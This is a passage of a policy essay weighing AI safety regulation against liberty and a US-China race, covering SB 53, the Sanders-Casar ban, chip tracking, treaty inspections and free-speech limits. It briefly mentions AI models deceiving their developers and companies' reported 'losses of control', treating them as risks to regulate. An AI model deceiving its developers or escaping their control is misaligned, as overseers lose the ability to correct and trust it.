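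American courts, elections and newspapers can still stop or expose many abuses of power, and China has nothing comparable. Anthropic could publicly refuse the Pentagon and stay in business, which a Chinese company could hardly do with the People's Liberation Army. How much this difference matters depends on whether those checks would survive once one government had overwhelmingly powerful AI, which nobody knows.

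A little arithmetic helps to compare a Chinese lead with the harm that a rule prevents. Suppose a rule reduces the chance of an AI disaster by *r* percentage points and increases the chance of a Chinese lead by *q* points. If a Chinese lead would be *k* times as bad as the disaster, the rule is worth having, leaving its other costs aside, when

***r* > *k* × *q***

| How bad a Chinese lead is, relative to the disaster | Needed if the rule adds 0.1 points to the chance of a Chinese lead | Needed if it adds 50 points |
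|---|---|---|
| Equally bad (*k* = 1) | More than 0.1 points off the risk of disaster | More than 50 points |
| A fifth as bad (*k* = 0.2) | More than 0.02 points | More than 10 points |
| A fiftieth as bad (*k* = 0.02) | More than 0.002 points | More than 1 point |

The numbers are illustrative. The left-hand column is meant to resemble a disclosure law, and the right-hand column a long American pause. Even someone who thought a Chinese lead would be as bad as the disaster should accept a disclosure law that cut the chance of disaster by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points. The same person could support the pause only if the risk of disaster were enormous and the pause removed most of it. The pause is easier to defend for people who think a Chinese lead would be bad but temporary.

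If the disaster is that people lose control of AI altogether, *k* should be well below 1 for nearly everyone, because people living under a Chinese-led order could still hope to change it. The main exception would be a permanent Chinese tyranny, which would remove that hope too.

A Chinese lead could also make such a disaster either more or less likely. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no group in China can act independently of it, so it would have strong reason to see an AI it couldn't control as a rival. It could also order every Chinese company to stop, without waiting for a legislature. But officials in such a system are often afraid to report bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who noticed a model deceiving its developers might depend on finding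 an official willing to listen, whereas an engineer in California could also go to the newspapers.

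## How much surveillance and central power enforcement would need

American safety laws also depend on engineers who are willing to report their employers. This falls far short of a power that can watch and coerce everyone, which the liberty objection says safety rules will lead to. How close a rule comes to creating such a power depends on whom its enforcers have to watch.

| Level | Whom or what to watch | Who watches | Strongest powers |
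|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | A handful of companies | State agencies, whistleblowers | Fines |
| 2. Testing with power to block | The same companies and their models | Government or licensed auditors | Blocking or reversing a release |
| 3. Pacing | The same companies' researchers and compute | Evaluators inside the companies | Reporting breaches; fines if there is a law |
| 4. National ban | Large data centres and cloud customers, possibly anyone with a capable model | A new federal department | Prison, closing companies, destroying systems |
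| 5. International treaty | Chip makers, owners of more than a few advanced chips, AI researchers | Foreign inspectors, intelligence agencies | Sanctions, sabotage, military force |

### Watching a few companies

California's SB 53 has AI companies write their own reports, including regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services about the risks of models they use only internally. The state doesn't send inspectors, and the office can't search a data centre or read anyone's conversations with a chatbot. If a company leaves something out, the state will probably learn of it only when an employee comes forward or something goes visibly wrong. California's complaint that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of its losses of control suggests that such light surveillance can miss a lot.

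A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would subject the same companies to closer scrutiny. LawAI, a legal research group, says private auditors would regularly judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. A centre in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. The bill would formally establish that centre, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Trahan's office.

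A power to block releases adds little surveillance but a lot of authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's evaluator couldn't stop a release, whereas the government could block one or reverse it afterwards under Anthropic's plan. Officials might read much the same test results under either plan, so fear of a police state gives little reason to choose between them, though fear of political favouritism is a very good reason to prefer OpenAI's.

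Pacing requires more monitoring, because outsiders can't tell whether a company is following a limit on using new models for AI research. Somebody has to see what the company's researchers do with their compute. Amodei therefore calls evaluators with employee-like access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The researchers would lose some privacy at work, much as bank traders do when compliance staff read their messages, but nobody else would lose any.

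### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a pause that would be fairly easy to police with a ban that might not be.

The pause in Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. If an Nvidia H100 chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 chips running for 90 days. Few organisations have that many chips, and together they draw several megawatts, so officials could find them from sales records and power bills.

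The ban also covers any system with at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three others: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and being able to modify its own functions.

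Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the ban would outlaw the models people use now. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Hacking is on the ban's list of capabilities too. Criminal penalties would also apply to people who break the law recklessly rather than intentionally.

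Reason is right about the bill's wording, which may reach even further than frontier companies, because it says no person may develop, *possess*, fund or deploy such a system. Many open-weight models can deceive people, so the ban, read literally, could apply to a student who has downloaded one. Enforcing it fully would mean finding out what is on people's computers. Prosecutors would surely start with OpenAI, and Casar told reporters the bill wouldn't pause all AI. But libertarians have good reason not to rely on prosecutors' restraint when the penalty is up to 20 years in prison.

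Legislators could fix much of this by applying the list only to systems above a compute threshold and specifying how strong each ability has to be. In a November interview, Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. That could be much narrower, but when the interviewer asked how it would work, he referred to the existing bill, which uses the term once without defining it.

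The bill also gives one department a great deal of power. Companies would need a federal charter to build or sell an advanced system. They would also have to submit plans before developing one and get approval before releasing it. Sanders and Casar want the agency to monitor frontier systems for as long as they exist and to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. A company that broke the law would face what their summary calls the "corporate death penalty", a common name for forced dissolution.

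The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore extend it by leaving posts empty, and Congress could extend it by refusing to fund them. A fixed expiry date would remove that risk.

Some people who want strong regulation also think the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and thinks a pause of several years might be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Democrats have since won control of Congress, but Trump could still veto the bill.

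A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI and propose oversight options, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would only study these options, but nationalisation would concentrate power more than any regulator would, and it could create the monopoly that Davidson and his co-authors think a coup would need.

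The least intrusive way to stop AI development might be to stop the construction of data centres. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would do this until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Local officials already know about every large building site, so nobody would have to watch researchers or customers. But the measure is crude, because it would stop a data centre meant for hospital records while letting companies go on training better models in the buildings they already have.

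### Tracking chips and cloud customers

To enforce a ban or a treaty, governments would need to find large collections of chips, wherever they were kept. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips for export to include a way to verify their location. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That is precise enough to distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Shenzhen, and it reveals nothing about what the chip is computing.

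Cotton wants to tag chips to keep them away from China. Astral Codex Ten points out that the same tags would be a key technology for monitoring an international AI pause. Some of the surveillance tools that critics of AI safety rules fear may therefore be built out of concern about the race with China.

Tracking chips isn't enough when people can rent them from cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It hadn't finalised the rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI. The rule would have covered only foreign customers, but cloud companies would have had to check all their customers to find out which ones were foreign.

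Bank reporting rules show how a fixed threshold can expand surveillance without a vote. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. Fifty years later the threshold was the same, although the original sum was then equivalent to over $75,000. Inflation had extended the rule to transactions that were much smaller in real terms. Banks now file more than 20 million of these reports a year. A fixed compute threshold could likewise cover more activity as computing gets cheaper.

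### A treaty and its inspectors

The most detailed plan for level 5 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor those above 10^22. People could keep using existing models.

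The treaty would require anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep them in a monitored facility. A gaming computer is far below that limit, but many universities and start-ups are above it. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. If a country built dangerous AI anyway, members could respond with sabotage or military attacks on its hardware.

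Checking what chips are doing is harder than counting them. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep the full training records, and inspectors would rerun small parts to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could check a random sample:

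**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s***

If 1% of the chips are working on a banned run, a sample of 300 catches at least one of them 95% of the time, however many chips there are in total. But this works only for chips that the inspectors know about and nobody has tampered with.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections", Roll Call reports. Nuclear inspections suggest that such an agreement needn't involve a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a few hundred inspectors, who count uranium and plutonium, seal containers and install cameras in foreign nuclear plants. They also take swabs to look for traces of secret enrichment. The agency can't punish a country that cheats, but it can refer the country to the UN Security Council, where five countries have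 a veto.

The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches further into private business. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories, and any member can demand a search of any site in another member country at short notice, though none had done so by 2025. American prosecutors used the law that implements the treaty against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction in 2014. The case shows that prosecutors can apply a law about weapons of mass destruction to a domestic quarrel, and that an independent court can stop them.

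Both systems have failed at times. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built a bomb, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention that bans them. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and by 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons.

An AI treaty would be harder to enforce for several reasons:

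- Nobody can copy uranium, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes.
- The atomic agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, a quantity that doesn't shrink much from year to year. The compute needed for a given AI ability does.
- A data centre can switch from serving customers to training a banned model without any visible change, and an inspector who looks closely enough to notice may also see trade secrets.
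- The nuclear treaty let five powers keep their weapons. An AI treaty would have to restrain the two strongest countries in AI.

Inspectors may find it easier to track new chips from the factory than to find a hidden enrichment plant, because almost all advanced chips depend on a few companies. These include ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips.

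The treaty would need two rival governments to cooperate in coercing every other country. Smaller countries might find that almost as worrying as a world government, which the treaty wouldn't need, at least at first.

### When dangerous abilities get cheaper

The hardest problem for people who write safety rules is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute an ability requires. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If an ability takes 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it takes:

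**10^26 ÷ 6^*t***

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 25 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 |

A government that wanted to keep this ability from people who would misuse it would begin by watching a few of the world's richest companies. After three years it would have to watch start-ups and university departments, and after five, anyone who could afford a single server. By then, controlling a dangerous enough ability might require something like Bostrom's freedom tags.

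The calculation also shows how quickly fixed thresholds would become ineffective. The computing power needed to reproduce the ability would fall below the Sanders-Casar threshold in about 15 months and below the treaty's ceiling in about two and a half years. A little over four years from now, 16 chips in an unmonitored building could reproduce it in 90 days. This is why Scher and colleagues want to ban some research as well as large training runs. If nobody found better algorithms, monitoring wouldn't have to expand to ever smaller groups of chips. But enforcing a research ban would require somebody to watch what researchers think about and publish, which is a much more serious intrusion than counting chips.

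The ability could spread more slowly in practice. Earlier researchers estimated that efficiency improved about threefold a year. At that rate, the ability would still require about 130 chips after five years. Davidson explained that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a figure based on frontier models may exaggerate what someone can do with four chips.

People could also get dangerous models sooner by downloading them instead of training their own. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Once a company in any country publishes a model's weights, training thresholds no longer limit who can use it. For dangers that one malicious person could cause, open-weight releases are a more urgent problem than gains in training efficiency. Stopping the releases would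 require China's agreement, or else control over what Americans may download.

One reply from supporters of rules is to **regulate only the frontier** and leave older abilities unregulated. This is sensible if the main danger is losing control of the most capable systems, since a few companies will always build those first. But compute is a poor way to define the frontier. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest applying rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research. A hobbyist wouldn't cross that spending threshold just because algorithms improved. Regulating only the frontier doesn't help with biological weapons, though, because an old model may be as dangerous as it ever was.

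Another option is to **control chips**. This slows the spread, but better algorithms also work on chips people already own, so chip controls alone only delay the problem.

The most promising response is to use the time to build defences. Companies can fix software before attackers have the same tools, as Anthropic's partner did with Firefox. For biological weapons, governments could require the companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders, which would mean watching a few suppliers instead of everyone with a computer. Three years might be enough to fix much of the software that matters most, but it is probably too short to provide vaccines and better ventilation everywhere.

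None of these replies covers an ability that is cheap to acquire, could cause a catastrophe and is impossible to defend against. If AI produces one, governments will have to choose between the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes and accepting the risk. They would face the same choice without safety rules, perhaps sooner.

### Free speech and the right to compute

American courts can strike down rules that restrict speech or take property, which limits how much surveillance and central power the government could use to enforce AI safety rules.

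Disclosure laws compel companies to speak. Since *Zauderer* in 1985, the Supreme Court has allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements in advertising. But in September 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, the social network, against a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the law forced companies to give opinions on contested subjects. SB 53 requires disclosures about weapons and cyberattacks, which are easier to defend in court, although a plan for managing an uncertain risk inevitably contains some opinion.

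Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. Courts have been much less receptive to laws that regulate content. In October 2024, for example, another judge blocked most of a California law against election deepfakes.

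Rules against publishing weights would revive the question of whether publishing code is protected speech. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish his encryption program. An appeals court panel ruled for him in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech. A year later a third court held that the government may still regulate what code does, and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Weights are billions of numbers that no human can read, so a court might well see them as more like a machine than like speech.

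The law on a model's answers is also unsettled. In May 2025 a judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide, said she wasn't prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A treaty that banned research would be the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because it would stop people from publishing ideas. In 1979 a judge did block a magazine article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

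Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It requires any government restriction on the private use of computers for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has since offered a model version to other states.

A law like Montana's would probably not stop a disclosure rule for a few large companies, since preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest. Such a law would be a serious obstacle to a state version of the Sanders-Casar ban on possession, but it can't stop Congress, because federal law overrides state law. People who want federal preemption of state AI laws would also be giving up this protection.

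### Whether the powers would last

Critics who raise the liberty objection also predict that governments would keep these powers after the danger had passed. The history of earlier controls is more mixed than they suggest.

Some emergency powers outlasted their emergencies. After September 2001, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and most people learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the part of the Patriot Act that the agency had relied on lapsed in 2020. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, to require AI companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

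Biden's reporting rule, however, lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it, and New York softened the RAISE Act before it took effect. Safety rules in biology have loosened too. In 1974 scientists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines. The experiments proved safer than people had feared, and the agency began relaxing the guidelines within two years.

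The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American limit on exporting fast computers. In 1996 exporters needed a licence to sell a military customer in China or Russia a machine that could do more than 2 billion operations a second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and by 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190 billion, choosing to give up control of older machines rather than police office computers. This is reassuring about liberty, but raising the limit worked because an old supercomputer isn't very dangerous. A government that believed a cheap AI model could help kill millions might keep the limit low and police ordinary computers.

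The controls that loosened mostly applied to companies or scientists who knew about them and could complain, while the phone records programme applied to people who didn't know it existed. By that standard, rules for frontier companies are among the less likely to become permanent, since those companies are rich, well informed and good at lobbying. Secret monitoring of cloud customers or researchers would be much more worrying.

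Astral Codex Ten uses the ratchet to argue *for* mild rules. Governments overreact after catastrophes, so even a small AI disaster could lead to harsh regulation of the industry, as the September 11 attacks did for aviation. A mild rule that made such a disaster less likely could prevent much harsher ones. This argument is persuasive if the mild rule works, but SB 53 didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face.
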